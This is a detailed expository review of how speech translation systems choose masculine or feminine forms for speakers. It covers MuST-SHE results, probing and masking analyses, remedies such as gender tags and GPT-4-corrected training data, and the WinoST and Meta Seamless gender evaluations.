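Low probe scores also need some caution, because a better probe might find more. On ordinary TED recordings, Fucci and colleagues compared their probe with a simpler one that averages all the vectors. The simpler probe scored 76 on ZeroSwot's encoder output, and theirs scored 90. They made this comparison only at points where gender was clearly recoverable, so some information may survive the adapters in a form that neither probe detects. An intervention, such as deleting the gender information from the vectors and checking whether the translations change, would settle the question, but they leave this to future work.

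### Thirteen cascades translating into German

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) holds a yearly competition for translation systems. For the 2024 edition, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues prepared a 200-segment German version of MuST-SHE and ran it on 13 systems from four teams, all of them cascades (*FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task*, 2024).

The systems did well when the sentence itself revealed the gender, with accuracy of 85 to 88% on feminine words and 79 to 83% on masculine ones. The 2020 cascade had been slightly better on masculine forms in such sentences.

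In first-person sentences, however, accuracy ranged from 39 to 68% on women's words and from 65 to 87% on men's words across the 13 systems. The averages were 49% and 79%, and every system was more accurate on men's words. Seven of the 13 used the wrong gender for women more often than the right one.

The direction of this gap is convincing, but its size is not well established. The test has only 23 first-person sentences by women and 23 by men, with 35 and 38 marked words respectively, and not all of those words were covered. The lowest figure for women, 39%, is 9 correct words out of 23, so a single word shifts the result by four points. The 13 systems translated the same few sentences, and several of the systems were variants from the same team. The researchers name the small number of words as the main limitation.

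On average, these cascades wrote masculine forms for 51% of women's covered words and 79% of men's, a difference of 28 points that must come from what the speakers said. ZeroSwot's difference in the other three languages was 26 points (49% and 75%). Wording alone might produce a difference of that size, though it looks like a partial response to the voice.

### Speech LLMs are mostly missing

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems, including six speech LLMs. It found cascades the most reliable overall, although the most recent speech LLMs matched or beat them in various settings. A study like this could have shown whether speech LLMs get speakers' gender right, but its 16 test sets do not include MuST-SHE. For gender, it relies on average quality for male and female speakers, and on a test in which the answer comes from the wording rather than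 the voice.

In *Contrastive Learning for Task-Independent SpeechLLM-Pretraining*, Züfle and Niehues (2024) ran MuST-SHE on speech LLMs they had built at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). They kept a speech encoder and the language model Llama 3.1 frozen and trained only the adapter between them. They were concerned that one of their training methods, which pulls the vectors for speech towards the vectors for the matching text, might remove everything the text doesn't contain, including gender.

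It apparently didn't. The best model trained this way had a gender accuracy of 78.4%, averaged over Spanish, French and Italian, compared with 72.2% for a cascade made from the same encoder and language model and 74.1% for a speech LLM whose adapter had first learned to transcribe.

These figures are of little use for judging accuracy on women's speech, though, because Züfle and Niehues report one accuracy for all speakers. A model could reach its score with a large gap between men and women or with no gap. The average almost certainly includes sentences whose words reveal the gender, because the cascade scored 72%, and a system without the voice should score not far above 50% on first-person sentences alone. The best speech LLM translated better than the cascade in general, so it may have gained its six points on those sentences rather than by using the voice.

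There seems to be no published MuST-SHE result, split by the speaker's gender, for the speech LLMs of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is indirect. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked three of these models for the perceived gender of the speaker in 180 synthetic recordings. Qwen3-Omni was right 98.3% of the time, OmniVinci 78.3% and LFM2-Audio 50%, which is chance. A model that can't tell male from female voices can't match gender forms to the speaker's voice. Qwen3-Omni could do so in principle, but Qwen2-Audio, an older model from the same family, also had the information and still followed the text.

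Speech LLMs don't yet judge gender forms well either. Züfle and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni the MuST-SHE recordings and had it score the correct translation and the gender-swapped one. It scored the correct version higher in only 32 to 38% of pairs. The figures are below 50% because ties, which were presumably common, counted as failures. SpeechQE, a dedicated quality metric that also uses the recording, scored the correct version higher in 31 to 37% of pairs. For now, testers still need MuST-SHE's method of matching individual words.

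### Who ran the replications

FBK, the institute that built MuST-SHE, produced most of this evidence. Gaido, Negri and Bentivogli, who co-wrote the 2025 study, also worked on the original test or its scoring, and their co-authors outside FBK are mainly at research institutes in Lisbon. In the German test, other teams built the systems and FBK did the measuring, which at least rules out FBK's own way of building systems as the cause of the gap.

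Conti and colleagues, a group that overlaps with FBK's, retested the TED-trained direct system and got 77 to 81% for women and 91 to 94% for men. These results nearly match those of the 2025 study, as expected with the same model and recordings, so the retest is closer to a reproduction than a replication.

Two runs come from outside the institute. One is the KIT experiment, although KIT and FBK both receive money from the same EU project, Meetween. The other is in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, which describes a system that its developers trained on about 75,000 hours of English speech and tested on translation into Spanish and Italian. This is the closest to a test of a commercial system.

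All of these teams, inside and outside FBK, used TED recordings and FBK's annotations and scoring method. They confirmed the gap on new systems and in a fourth target language, but their results would all share any peculiarity of TED speakers or of the marked words.

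## What makes a system choose the masculine or the feminine form

Of the three systems in the 2025 MuST-SHE comparison, only the oldest, which was trained only on TED talks, usually used feminine forms for women. Conti and colleagues examined how that system chooses a gender and compared it with three others that FBK researchers had trained on the same talks. Their results bear on the usual explanation for the masculine default, that systems copy the imbalance in their training data.

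### Same talks, different results

The TED-trained system is a single Transformer, the standard neural network design for translation, and handles several target languages. The other three are Conformers, one each for Spanish, French and Italian, whose encoders add filters that respond to short local patterns in the sound. All four models learned only from MuST-C, where men do about 70% of the talking.

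The Transformer's gender accuracy was 77 to 81% on women's words about themselves and 91 to 94% on men's. The Conformers were less accurate, with 39 to 50% on women's words and 73 to 77% on men's.

Systems trained on the same talks differed by 28 to 41 points on women's words, so the imbalance in those talks can't explain the gap between systems. The imbalance may still explain why all of them did better with men. The cause of the gap is harder to identify, because the Transformer differs from the Conformers both in its encoder and in covering several languages at once.

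### Word counts in the training data

Conti and colleagues took each word that a system produced to refer to the speaker and counted how often its masculine and feminine forms occur in the MuST-C translations. On average, the masculine form accounted for 68 to 72% of the occurrences.

Most of the feminine forms the Transformer wrote belonged to words that are more often masculine in the training data: 173 of 197 in Spanish (88%), 86% in French and 92% in Italian. It therefore wasn't just choosing the more common form of each word. Its masculine forms were nearly always the more common ones (221 of 243 in Spanish). Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general expectation that masculine forms are more likely, rather than a separate preference for each word.

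The counts rule out the crudest kind of copying, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of these words are more common in the masculine, so almost any feminine form a system writes will be the rarer one. The Conformers show nearly the same proportions (84 to 89%), even though they put at least half of women's words in the masculine. Word frequency could also still influence the choice. Testing this would mean checking whether systems get women's words wrong more often when the masculine is especially dominant in training, which the published counts don't allow because they mix correct and wrong forms.

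### The decoder without the audio

During training, a decoder learns which word sequences are likely in the target language, independent of any particular recording. Researchers call this the internal language model.

To isolate the decoder's own preference, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms of each gendered word. They divided the masculine form's probability by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means no preference and 1 means the masculine form gets all the probability.

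Without audio, the Transformer's decoder showed a stronger masculine preference than the training data, scoring 0.76 in Spanish, 0.81 in French and 0.73 in Italian. The Conformers' decoders scored 0.63 to 0.64, a weaker preference than in the data. The Transformer worked best for women even though its decoder was more biased.

The Transformer made up for this by using the recording. Between 70 and 78% of the feminine forms it produced were ones that its decoder alone rated as less likely. In one translation into Italian, a woman says she has become something, which requires either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). The decoder alone gave the masculine a probability of 0.85, but with the audio, the feminine got 0.99. For the Conformers, only about half of the feminine forms were ones the decoder alone rated as less likely, and their choices with and without audio were more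 closely correlated (0.62 to 0.65, against 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer).

The audio still has some influence on the measurement, because the decoder sees the words already written, and a feminine participle early in a sentence presumably makes a later feminine adjective more likely. This may be why, even with zeros in place of the audio, the Transformer's score was only 0.58 to 0.71 for words that ended up feminine and 0.85 to 0.88 for words that ended up masculine.

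An earlier intervention shows that the internal language model affects the translations and doesn't merely accompany them. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, took a speech translation system trained on MuST-C and changed how it scores a candidate translation, without retraining it:

score = log p(translation, given the audio) − a × log p(translation, internal language model) + b × log p(translation, external language model)

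The weights a and b set the strength of each correction. The subtracted term estimates what the decoder would write regardless of the recording. The added term comes from a separate language model trained only on sentences in which the person saying "I" is a woman, or only on sentences in which that person is a man. The researchers collected these sentences, such as "Soy nueva en esta zona" ("I am new to this area", said by a woman), by searching the web for grammatical patterns. They chose the language model that matched the speaker's known gender.

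Gender accuracy for women's words rose from 46% to 77% in Spanish, from 52% to 79% in French and from 50% to 75% in Italian. Accuracy for men's words also rose, by 8 to 12 points, and BLEU did not fall significantly. Adding the external model without subtracting the internal one always helped less, so the decoder's own tendencies account for part of the masculine default. The method also slowed the system, which produced 40% fewer word pieces per second.

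### Which parts of the recording matter

Conti and colleagues then asked what in the sound leads a system to a feminine or a masculine form. Their method works on the spectrogram:

1. Divide the spectrogram into small regions that follow the structure of the sound.
2. Run the translation many times, masking a random selection of regions each time.
3. Score each region by how far masking it shifts the probability from one form to the other, for instance from "diventata" to "diventato".
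4. Mask the highest-scoring regions, between 1 and 20% of the total, and check whether the system now writes the opposite gender.

If masking a piece of sound in the last step flips the gender, that sound was part of the cause, whereas probing shows only that information is present. Masking flipped the gender for 37 to 47% of the words, depending on the system and language. The analysis of causes covers only those words, so more than half of the choices remain unexplained.

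| System | Target language | Feminine forms that flipped | Masculine forms that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Spanish | 60.8% | 19.2% |
| Transformer | French | 66.7% | 24.9% |
| Transformer | Italian | 52.2% | 21.1% |
| Conformers | Spanish | 47.5% | 33.6% |
| Conformers | French | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| Conformers | Italian | 44.7% | 41.3% |

Feminine forms flipped more often than masculine ones in all six comparisons, and two to three times as often in the Transformer. This fits the earlier finding. Without the sound that indicates gender, the decoder defaults to the masculine, so feminine forms depend on the recording and masculine forms mostly don't.

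The most influential part of the recording was often the word "I". In the Transformer, "I" was the top-scoring word for 36 to 46% of the flipped forms, and "I" together with words such as "my" and "I've" for 43 to 54%. The true share is probably higher, because the software that matched words to stretches of sound was imprecise and several of the other top words ("was", "when", "and") often appear next to "I".

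Conti and colleagues compare this with how text translation programs use "she" and "he". When a text contains "she", a program can make a later "teacher" feminine. A written "I" has no gender, but a recorded "I" has a voice, and the Transformer seems to link words that refer to the speaker back to that sound. The Conformers did this much less. Words like "I" ranked first for only 15 to 20% of their flipped forms, and in Italian they were no more frequent among the flipped forms than among all forms.

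Researchers, including Bentivogli and colleagues in 2020, had generally assumed that pitch was the useful cue. But the masking scores were highest between 350 and 2,500 hertz, where the formants lie. Formants are the frequencies that a person's vocal tract amplifies. They distinguish one vowel from another and tend to be lower in men's voices than in women's. The scores peaked at roughly 500–900 and 1,200–1,600 hertz for masculine forms, and at 800–1,100 and 1,400–1,800 hertz for feminine forms.

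Pitch may still play a role. In 99.9% of the Transformer's flipped forms, the masked regions included at least some of the pitch range (80 to 350 hertz). A voice's pitch also determines the spacing of its overtones, which run up through the formant range, so a high score in that range doesn't rule out pitch as a cue. The safer conclusion, which Conti and colleagues draw, is that changing a recording's pitch alone would not hide the speaker's gender from such a system.

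These findings come from four models and 309 to 453 words per language. The study used models with public training data so that the words in that data could be counted, but the explanation may not hold for larger systems that do far worse with women's voices.

### Learning from text translations

Large systems pick up masculine forms from machine-translated training data, which a system trained only on TED talks doesn't have. Human translations of speech are scarce, so developers run existing transcripts of English recordings through a text translation program and train the speech system on the output. The speech system then learns the text program's masculine default.

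In 2020, Gaido and colleagues measured gender accuracy at each stage of training a speech translation system. They used knowledge distillation, in which a student system learns to reproduce the word probabilities of a teacher, here a strong text translation program. The teacher scored 16% on women's words in both Italian and French. After distillation, the speech system reached 21% in Italian and 27% in French. A final round of training on human translations, without the teacher, raised these to 34% and 32%. Distillation helps general quality, and the finished system beat the best cascade from the earlier MuST-SHE experiment on BLEU, but distillation also passed on the teacher's tendency to choose masculine forms.

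*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* reports the same problem on a larger scale, in a Microsoft baseline trained on about 90 million recorded utterances. Men spoke 68% of those for which the speaker's gender was known. The Spanish and Italian translations came from Microsoft's text translation service. Microsoft's researchers tested the baseline, SeamlessM4T and Nvidia's speech model Canary on the first-person sentences of MuST-SHE.

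| System | Who ran the test | Target language | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft baseline | Microsoft | Spanish | 10.1% | 98.6% |
| Microsoft baseline | Microsoft | Italian | 8.8% | 96.6% |
| Canary | Microsoft | Spanish | 10.8% | 98.2% |
| SeamlessM4T | Microsoft | Spanish | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| SeamlessM4T | Microsoft | Italian | 14.7% | 94.4% |
| SeamlessM4T | Fucci and colleagues | Spanish | 12.1% | 90.6% |
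| SeamlessM4T | Fucci and colleagues | Italian | 13.3% | 91.4% |

This is a valuable replication of the masculine default, because Microsoft is independent of FBK and published its figures for SeamlessM4T before FBK did. The two sets of results for that model agree to within three points for Italian but differ more for Spanish. The teams may have tested different releases, since Microsoft's paper cites a later report on the Seamless models than FBK's does. They also tested different sentences, because Microsoft set aside part of MuST-SHE for tuning. Either way, three companies' systems gave women the feminine form for fewer than one word in six.

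Newer text translation programs still favor masculine forms. *ConGA* (2026) found that two translators built on large language models used masculine forms far more often than feminine ones when the English gave no clue to a person's gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) found that tuning a language model for translation makes it better at using explicit clues, such as "she", but doesn't necessarily weaken its underlying preference.

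Developers who rely on automatic quality scores are also unlikely to notice gender errors. Züfle and colleagues built several new metrics that use the recording as well as the translation. These scored the correctly gendered translation higher in only 51 to 58% of MuST-SHE pairs, no better than COMETKiwi, which uses only text. The researchers suspect, among other causes, that the human ratings such metrics are based on include too few examples in which the speaker's voice matters.

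### Telling the system the speaker's gender

Gaido and colleagues wanted a system that produces the right masculine or feminine forms when given the speaker's gender in advance. They tried two ways of supplying the gender, both starting from the finished 2020 system.

One method was to give the system a "female" or "male" tag along with the audio. The tag worked best at the start of the decoder's output, where the decoder reads it before writing the first word. The other method was to make two copies of the system and continue training one on women's talks and the other on men's.

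Across all speakers, accuracy in Italian was 56% for the original system, 67% with the tag and 87% with separate models. In French it was 56%, 70% and 86%. Separate models raised accuracy by about 30 points with no loss of BLEU. For women alone, they raised it from 34% to 80% in Italian and from 32% to 79% in French. The tag raised women's accuracy in Italian to 70%, but men's fell from 80% to 64%.

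Two separate models take more work to maintain than one, so the tag's weak result was a practical problem. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023), in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, suspected that the original system had already come to rely on the speaker's voice, and that further training with tags couldn't undo this. So they trained a tagged model from scratch on MuST-C for comparison, and tested two ways of stopping the further-trained model from using the voice.

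The first, gradient reversal, attaches a small classifier that predicts the speaker's gender from the encoder's vectors, and trains the encoder to make the classifier fail. The other alters the training recordings by shifting the pitch and formants of a woman's voice towards a man's, or the reverse, while keeping the tag and the translation the same.

To check whether a model follows the tag or the voice, the researchers also gave it the wrong tag on purpose and counted how often it produced the forms the tag called for. The table shows gender accuracy in Italian.

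| Model | Women, correct tag | Men, correct tag | Woman's voice, "male" tag | Man's voice, "female" tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 73.3% | 92.5% | 80.9% | 56.1% |
| Tag, further training | 66.8% | 78.0% | 64.6% | 47.1% |
| Same, with gradient reversal | 60.7% | 85.9% | 77.0% | 43.3% |
| Same, with 80% of voices altered | 69.3% | 81.1% | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Tag, trained from scratch | 84.0% | 92.7% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

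The model trained from scratch did best in every column, which supports the suspicion about the starting point. The other two remedies did much worse. Gradient reversal made results worse for women, because the model lost some of the voice cue and produced more masculine forms instead of using the tag. This is a problem for the common idea in fairness research that removing gender information from a system's internal vectors makes it fairer, since here that information was the only thing countering the masculine default.

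Even the best tagged model didn't always follow the tag. With a "female" tag, it wrote feminine forms for 84% of women's words but only 69% of men's, while a "male" tag worked equally well on both. The separate models of 2020 had almost the same 15-point difference in Italian. Some of the difference may come from the voice, and some from what men and women talk about, since swapping a tag doesn't change the speaker's words.

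### Correcting the translations instead

The Microsoft team had a language model correct the training translations. They first kept only recordings whose transcripts contain a first-person word such as "I" or "my", about 19% of their data, because they reasoned that words referring to the speaker rarely occur without one. In a part of MuST-SHE that they used for tuning, 98% of the first-person sentences had such a word. From the recordings they kept, they drew two million utterances, half by women and half by men.

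OpenAI's GPT-4 then rewrote each translation in a masculine and a feminine version. Its prompt included instructions to change as few words as possible and leave other people's gender alone, along with ten worked examples with reasoning. In the team's check on MuST-SHE sentences, GPT-4 got the speaker's forms right 94% of the time in Spanish and 93% in Italian. Without the reasoning, it sometimes changed other people's gender.

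Further training mixed these corrected translations with ordinary ones at a ratio of four to one. An added objective, the opposite of gradient reversal, trained the encoder to produce vectors from which a small classifier could predict the speaker's gender.

| Target language | Women: before | Women: after | Men: before | Men: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10.1% | 87.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
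| Italian | 8.8% | 84.7% | 96.6% | 96.1% |

The gain for women was 76 to 77 points, and women's BLEU scores rose by 2.5 to 4 points because the forms now matched the human translations. BLEU for men fell by less than one point. Accuracy rose slightly on sentences whose words reveal the gender. These are the highest figures for women among the compared systems that use only the voice.

Conti and colleagues cite the Microsoft work as an example of rebalancing training data and warn that rebalancing alone may not be enough. Their own comparison shows that systems can use the same data very differently. But two million corrected examples evidently led a system that had made almost no use of women's voices to use them. The extra encoder objective also helped, mostly when the share of ordinary translations was higher. The remaining gap of 10 to 11 points between men and women is about the same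 as the TED-trained Transformer's in Spanish. Microsoft trained on internal recordings, so outside groups cannot rerun the experiment exactly.

### Whether a system should go by the voice

A system that chooses the form based on the speaker's voice misgenders anyone whose voice suggests the wrong gender, and it does so more reliably as it gets better at the test.

Microsoft's Spanish figures allow a rough estimate of accuracy for speakers whose voices would lead a system to choose the wrong forms. Every covered word is either masculine or feminine, so the accuracy for them is 100% minus the accuracy for speakers with similar voices who need the opposite forms. A boy or transgender man whose voice resembles those of the women in the test would have received the correct masculine forms about 90% of the time from the baseline, by accident, but 13% of the time after the corrections. A transgender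 woman whose voice resembles the men's would have received feminine forms for 1% of words before the corrections and 3% after. Voice-based systems thus help most women, but they barely help her and make his translations less accurate. These figures are calculated rather than observed, because MuST-SHE includes very few such speakers.

The main argument for using the speaker's voice is that it causes far fewer errors than defaulting to the masculine, because women are about half of all speakers and the voice misleads the system for far fewer people. Fucci and colleagues accept that systems which retain gender information are fairer to women. But besides the risk of misgendering, they point out that automatic decisions based on bodily traits conflict with established ethical principles. Conti and colleagues object that inferring gender from the voice equates it with sex, treating it as biological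 rather than social. The 2023 paper by Fucci and colleagues adds that this would reinforce stereotypes about how men and women should sound, at the expense of transgender people and people with diseases of the larynx.

A system that ignores the speaker's voice and has no other information still assigns everyone a gender, and because it defaults to the masculine, that gender is nearly always wrong for women. The objections to using the voice are strongest where a better source of information about gender is available.

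One such source is the speaker. Microsoft's team also trained a version with three settings, "masculine", "feminine" and "auto". For the first two, they deliberately included training pairs in which the voice and the requested forms disagree, such as a man's recording with a feminine translation. The "masculine" setting produced masculine forms for 90% of covered words in Spanish and 88% in Italian, whoever was speaking. The "feminine" setting produced feminine forms for 89% in Spanish and 88% in Italian.

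Further training can make a system follow a stated gender, which FBK's 2023 experiment had failed to do without training from scratch. Microsoft probably succeeded because it used many examples in which the voice conflicted with the stated gender, and because its baseline had hardly used the voice, so further training had no reliance on it to undo. The "auto" setting, which relies on the voice, was about four to six points less accurate for women and men than the version without settings.

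Declared gender suits lectures and recorded talks better than conversations between strangers, because somebody knows who is speaking and can enter their gender beforehand. Fucci and colleagues also point out that people's preferences can change, so a stored label can go out of date. Systems usually offer only two options. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) argues that a program that makes non-binary people pick "male" or "female" forces them to misgender themselves. Microsoft's team mentions non-binary speakers as one reason for its settings, but neither fixed setting gives them suitable forms, and the paper leaves the problem to future work.

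Neutral wording would avoid the choice, but Gaido and colleagues note that it is difficult to use throughout a text in languages with grammatical gender. Speech translation systems have few examples to learn it from, since the human translators of MuST-C didn't attempt it, and *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* reports that even the best text translation systems struggle with it. MuST-SHE doesn't reward it either, since a system that used neutral phrases wherever possible would lose coverage and gain nothing in accuracy.

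## Other test sets and more languages: WinoST and Meta's Seamless evaluations

Every MuST-SHE result depends on TED speakers and on words that FBK marked. Two other evaluations of gender in speech translation use different sentences: WinoST, from a university group in Barcelona, and Meta's Seamless evaluation. Both found that systems favor masculine forms, which supports the masculine default. Neither compared male with female speakers, so they can't show whether a system treats women's voices differently from men's.

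### WinoST: 3,888 sentences in one voice

Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego (2020), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation*, had an American woman read aloud WinoMT, a test for text translation programs. The recordings, called WinoST, contain 3,888 English sentences and last about six hours. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2022.

Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and uses a pronoun for one of them, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Here "she" is the developer, so a Spanish translation needs the feminine "desarrolladora". Some sentences match occupational stereotypes, such as male developers and female hairdressers, and others reverse them.

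The test has three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translation gives the person the right gender.
- The male–female gap (ΔG) is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. F1 falls when a system misses the forms for one gender and also when it uses those forms for the wrong people.
- The stereotype gap (ΔS) is accuracy on stereotypical sentences minus accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones.

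The two gaps measure different biases. If men and women are equally common in both kinds of sentence, a system that always uses masculine forms has a very large male–female gap but no stereotype gap. A system that relies only on stereotypes has a very large stereotype gap and perhaps no male–female gap.

Costa-jussà and colleagues trained direct systems on MuST-C for four target languages. The table lists their results alongside the best accuracy that commercial text translation programs reached on WinoMT in 2019.

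| Target language | Accuracy | Male–female gap | Stereotype gap | Best text program, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 51.0% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 74.1% |
| Spanish | 45.2% | 25.7 | 12.3 | 59.4% |
| French | 43.2% | 13.7 | 14.5 | 63.6% |
| Italian | 37.3% | 23.6 | 5.6 | 42.4% |

The paper's text gives 25.7 as the Spanish stereotype gap, but its table lists that number as the male–female gap. The table is almost certainly right, because the same sentence in the text describes the number as a bias towards male translations. The largest stereotype gap was therefore the French one.

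The systems favoured men in all four languages, but only barely in German. Spanish and Italian had similar male–female gaps but quite different stereotype gaps, so the Italian system's errors look more like a general default to masculine forms. Stereotypes still mattered for particular words, with "nurse" always translated as feminine in Spanish and Italian, and "developer" always as masculine in Italian and French.

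In several errors, the translation reflected the pronoun's gender but did not apply it to the occupation. In one sentence, a construction worker asks a nurse for an examination "because she was injured". The Spanish system used the feminine "herida" for "injured" but the masculine "el trabajador" for the worker. The French system correctly translated "she" as "elle" in a sentence about a farmer, but used the masculine "l'agriculteur" for the farmer.

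WinoST's accuracy figures are lower than they would be on a test of gender alone. Unlike gender accuracy on MuST-SHE, they are shares of all sentences, so a mistranslated occupation seems to count as an error. Mistranslations were probably common, since a speech recogniser that the group ran on the recordings misspelled 680 occupations. The Italian system's accuracy of 37% therefore doesn't mean that it chose the wrong gender more often than the right one.

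Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that speech translation scored below text translation partly because it is harder and its general quality is lower. But quality doesn't explain the order of the four languages, since the German system had the lowest BLEU score (17.8) and the highest gender accuracy. BLEU scores are only loosely comparable across target languages, though.

### Gender in the words and gender in the voice

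WinoST can't reveal bias towards the speaker, because one woman reads every sentence. Adding more voices wouldn't change this, because the correct translation never depends on the reader's gender. For example, if a sentence refers to a developer as "she", the developer should be translated as a woman whether a man or a woman reads it.

The information also survives transcription. Leaving aside the misspelled occupations, the recogniser got 98.7% of the pronouns right. A cascade is therefore at no disadvantage on this test, as with Category 2 of MuST-SHE.

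| Where the gender information is | Example of a test | Can a cascade get it right? | What errors reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the words | WinoST | Yes | The system ignores a pronoun or follows a stereotype |
| In the voice | MuST-SHE, Category 1 | Only by luck | The system doesn't use the voice |
| In neither | Meta's test | There is no single right answer | Which gender the system prefers by default |

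Costa-jussà and colleagues compare WinoST with MuST-SHE and describe only MuST-SHE as covering the speaker's voice. They leave recordings by different speakers to future work. Readers could easily misread the WinoST figures as evidence that systems serve women's voices badly, because the voice is a woman's and the introduction mentions that speech recognisers have made more errors with women. Nobody knows whether recordings of a man reading the same sentences would have led to more or fewer than 680 misspelled occupations.

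A second version of WinoST in a man's voice would make the test set more useful. It could show whether the reader's voice makes a system more likely to translate other people in the sentence with the reader's gender, an interference that Bentivogli and colleagues suspected in 2020. Researchers would have to make a new recording or synthesise one from the text, because the licence forbids using the existing recordings for voice conversion. Liu and colleagues applied this crossed design, which compares the same words in a male and a female voice, to speech LLMs.

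### Meta's test of the default

Meta tested its SeamlessM4T models on Multilingual HolisticBias, a set of short sentences about people with various characteristics, such as "I'm a homemaker" or "I have friends who are fifty years old". The English sentences don't indicate anyone's gender. For languages that mark it, the set has masculine and feminine translations, such as the Spanish "Soy amo de casa" and "Soy ama de casa" for "I'm a homemaker".

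The recordings are synthetic. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) describes generating speech for 325 sentences with a text-to-speech model from Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project, but doesn't state whether the English voice sounds like a man or a woman.

The scoring resembles the swapped translations of MuST-SHE but uses chrF, a metric that compares two texts by the short strings of characters they share. Meta's researchers preferred it to BLEU because the sentences average only six words. They scored each output against the masculine and feminine translations, then took the difference. If a system writes "Soy amo de casa", it scores 100 against the masculine version and about 58 against the feminine one. A single different letter lowers the score that much because it belongs to many of the strings.

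Real translations also differ from both versions in other ways, so the average difference was smaller. SeamlessM4T scored 49.9 against the masculine versions and 45.0 against the feminine ones. Meta's researchers report this as a relative gap of 10.9%, which they summarise as a preference of about 10% for the masculine.

That summary can mislead because the figure compares scores for whole sentences, not the share of words in each gender. A system that wrote masculine forms almost everywhere could still have a gap of about 10%. SeamlessM4T came close to writing masculine forms that often on MuST-SHE, even for women talking about themselves.

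### How much the gap varies by language

Meta's test covers many more languages than WinoST or MuST-SHE. Its 25 target languages for text output include Arabic, Urdu, Marathi, Tamil and seven Slavic languages. The masculine version scored higher in every language except Thai. SeamlessM4T's largest gaps were in Catalan (10.3 points), Slovak (10.1) and Spanish (10.0), about twice the average of 4.9.

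Meta ran the same test on a cascade of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and the NLLB text translation model. The cascade's largest gaps were in Catalan (10.7), Spanish (10.3) and Arabic (10.2), and Thai was no exception. Its average relative gap was 11.2%, practically the same as SeamlessM4T's. Access to the audio therefore made no visible difference, which is expected when the sentences are neutral and the voice never changes.

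Much of the variation between languages probably comes from grammar. Danish, Dutch and Swedish adjectives don't change with a person's gender, so the masculine and feminine translations differ less and a large gap is hardly possible. Some of the gap also comes from correct translations. In Spanish, "friends" becomes "amigos" if the group is mixed or its gender is unknown, and Meta's researchers point out that the masculine plural is also the generic one in such languages. A system that follows this usage would add to its measured bias.

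Another problem is that Meta doesn't state whether the synthetic voice is male or female. This doesn't matter for a sentence about friends, but it does for "I'm a homemaker," which describes the speaker. The masculine translation "amo de casa" misgenders a speaker who sounds like a woman, but it is the form a voice-based system should choose for one who sounds like a man. This probably had little effect on SeamlessM4T's results, because the model makes so little use of the voice. For a system that follows the voice, such as the TED-trained Transformer, scores on the same test would depend partly on which voice Meta had picked.

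The test does handle neutral wording better than MuST-SHE. Meta's researchers say that "I'm a Confucianist" should ideally become "Je suis une personne confucianiste", which fits anyone, instead of the masculine "Je suis un confucianiste". A neutral rewording matches the masculine and feminine versions about equally well, so it adds little to the gap. In MuST-SHE it would only lower coverage.

### Spoken output, translation into English and the second version

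For spoken output, Meta's researchers transcribed the translated speech and scored the transcript in the same way. The relative gap was 10.6%, and it was again largest for Catalan, Spanish and Slovak. When they used BLASER 2.0, a metric that compares vector representations of speech and text, the gap was only 0.6%, and it was negligible for French.

The BLASER result is weak evidence about the translations, because the metric is barely sensitive to gender forms. Züfle and colleagues later tested a version of BLASER 2.0 on MuST-SHE's pairs of correct and gender-swapped translations, and it scored the correct one higher in about 52% of pairs.

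The evaluation also tested translation from 18 languages into English. The researchers synthesised the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence and compared the quality of the English translations. SeamlessM4T did better with the masculine version in 15 of the 18 languages, and Whisper in 16. The average gap was under two points, but for SeamlessM4T it reached 6.4 in Tamil and 5.0 in Urdu.

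The two recordings differ in their text, so this is a fault in handling feminine words, not women's voices. Synthetic speech may also have distorted some results. Arabic sentences did better in the feminine version, the opposite of an earlier test on text, and Meta's researchers suspect they used the wrong language code in the text-to-speech model.

Later in 2023, Meta repeated the tests on the second version of SeamlessM4T for its report *Seamless* (2023). The new model translated better overall, and its gap between masculine and feminine input shrank slightly, from 3.7% to 3.3%. But its relative gap in favor of masculine output rose slightly, from 10.9% to 11.1%, and in transcripts of spoken output it worsened by 2.2 percentage points. Meta's researchers concluded that better general quality makes a model more robust to gendered input, but that the masculine default needs a separate remedy.

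The same report describes a red-teaming exercise, in which testers tried to provoke serious errors by varying what they said and how they said it. In 438 attempts on the second version with text output, they recorded 13 cases of gender bias. They found no cases of pitch bias among 301 spoken outputs, and two in 1,168 attempts on SeamlessExpressive, a related model that preserves vocal style. These counts can't replace a comparison of male and female speakers, because the testers were looking for many kinds of failure at once.

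### Languages without a test of the speaker's gender

Nearly all tests of the speaker's own gender use translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian, and the 2026 study of quality metrics by Züfle and colleagues used the same three languages. Meta's evaluations cover 25 languages, but they don't extend these tests to other languages.

The restriction matters because other languages mark the speaker's gender in different places. "I bought a car" is neutral in Spanish, French and Italian, but in Russian a man says "ya kupil" and a woman "ya kupila". Polish, Czech and Ukrainian also mark gender in the past tense. Hindi marks it even in the present, and Microsoft's *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* gives the example "I go to school", although it tested only Spanish and Italian. In these languages, a system that defaults to masculine forms would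 make women sound like men far more often, even in ordinary sentences. But the error rate per word could be lower, since the gender gap in the Romance languages was much smaller for verbs than for job titles.

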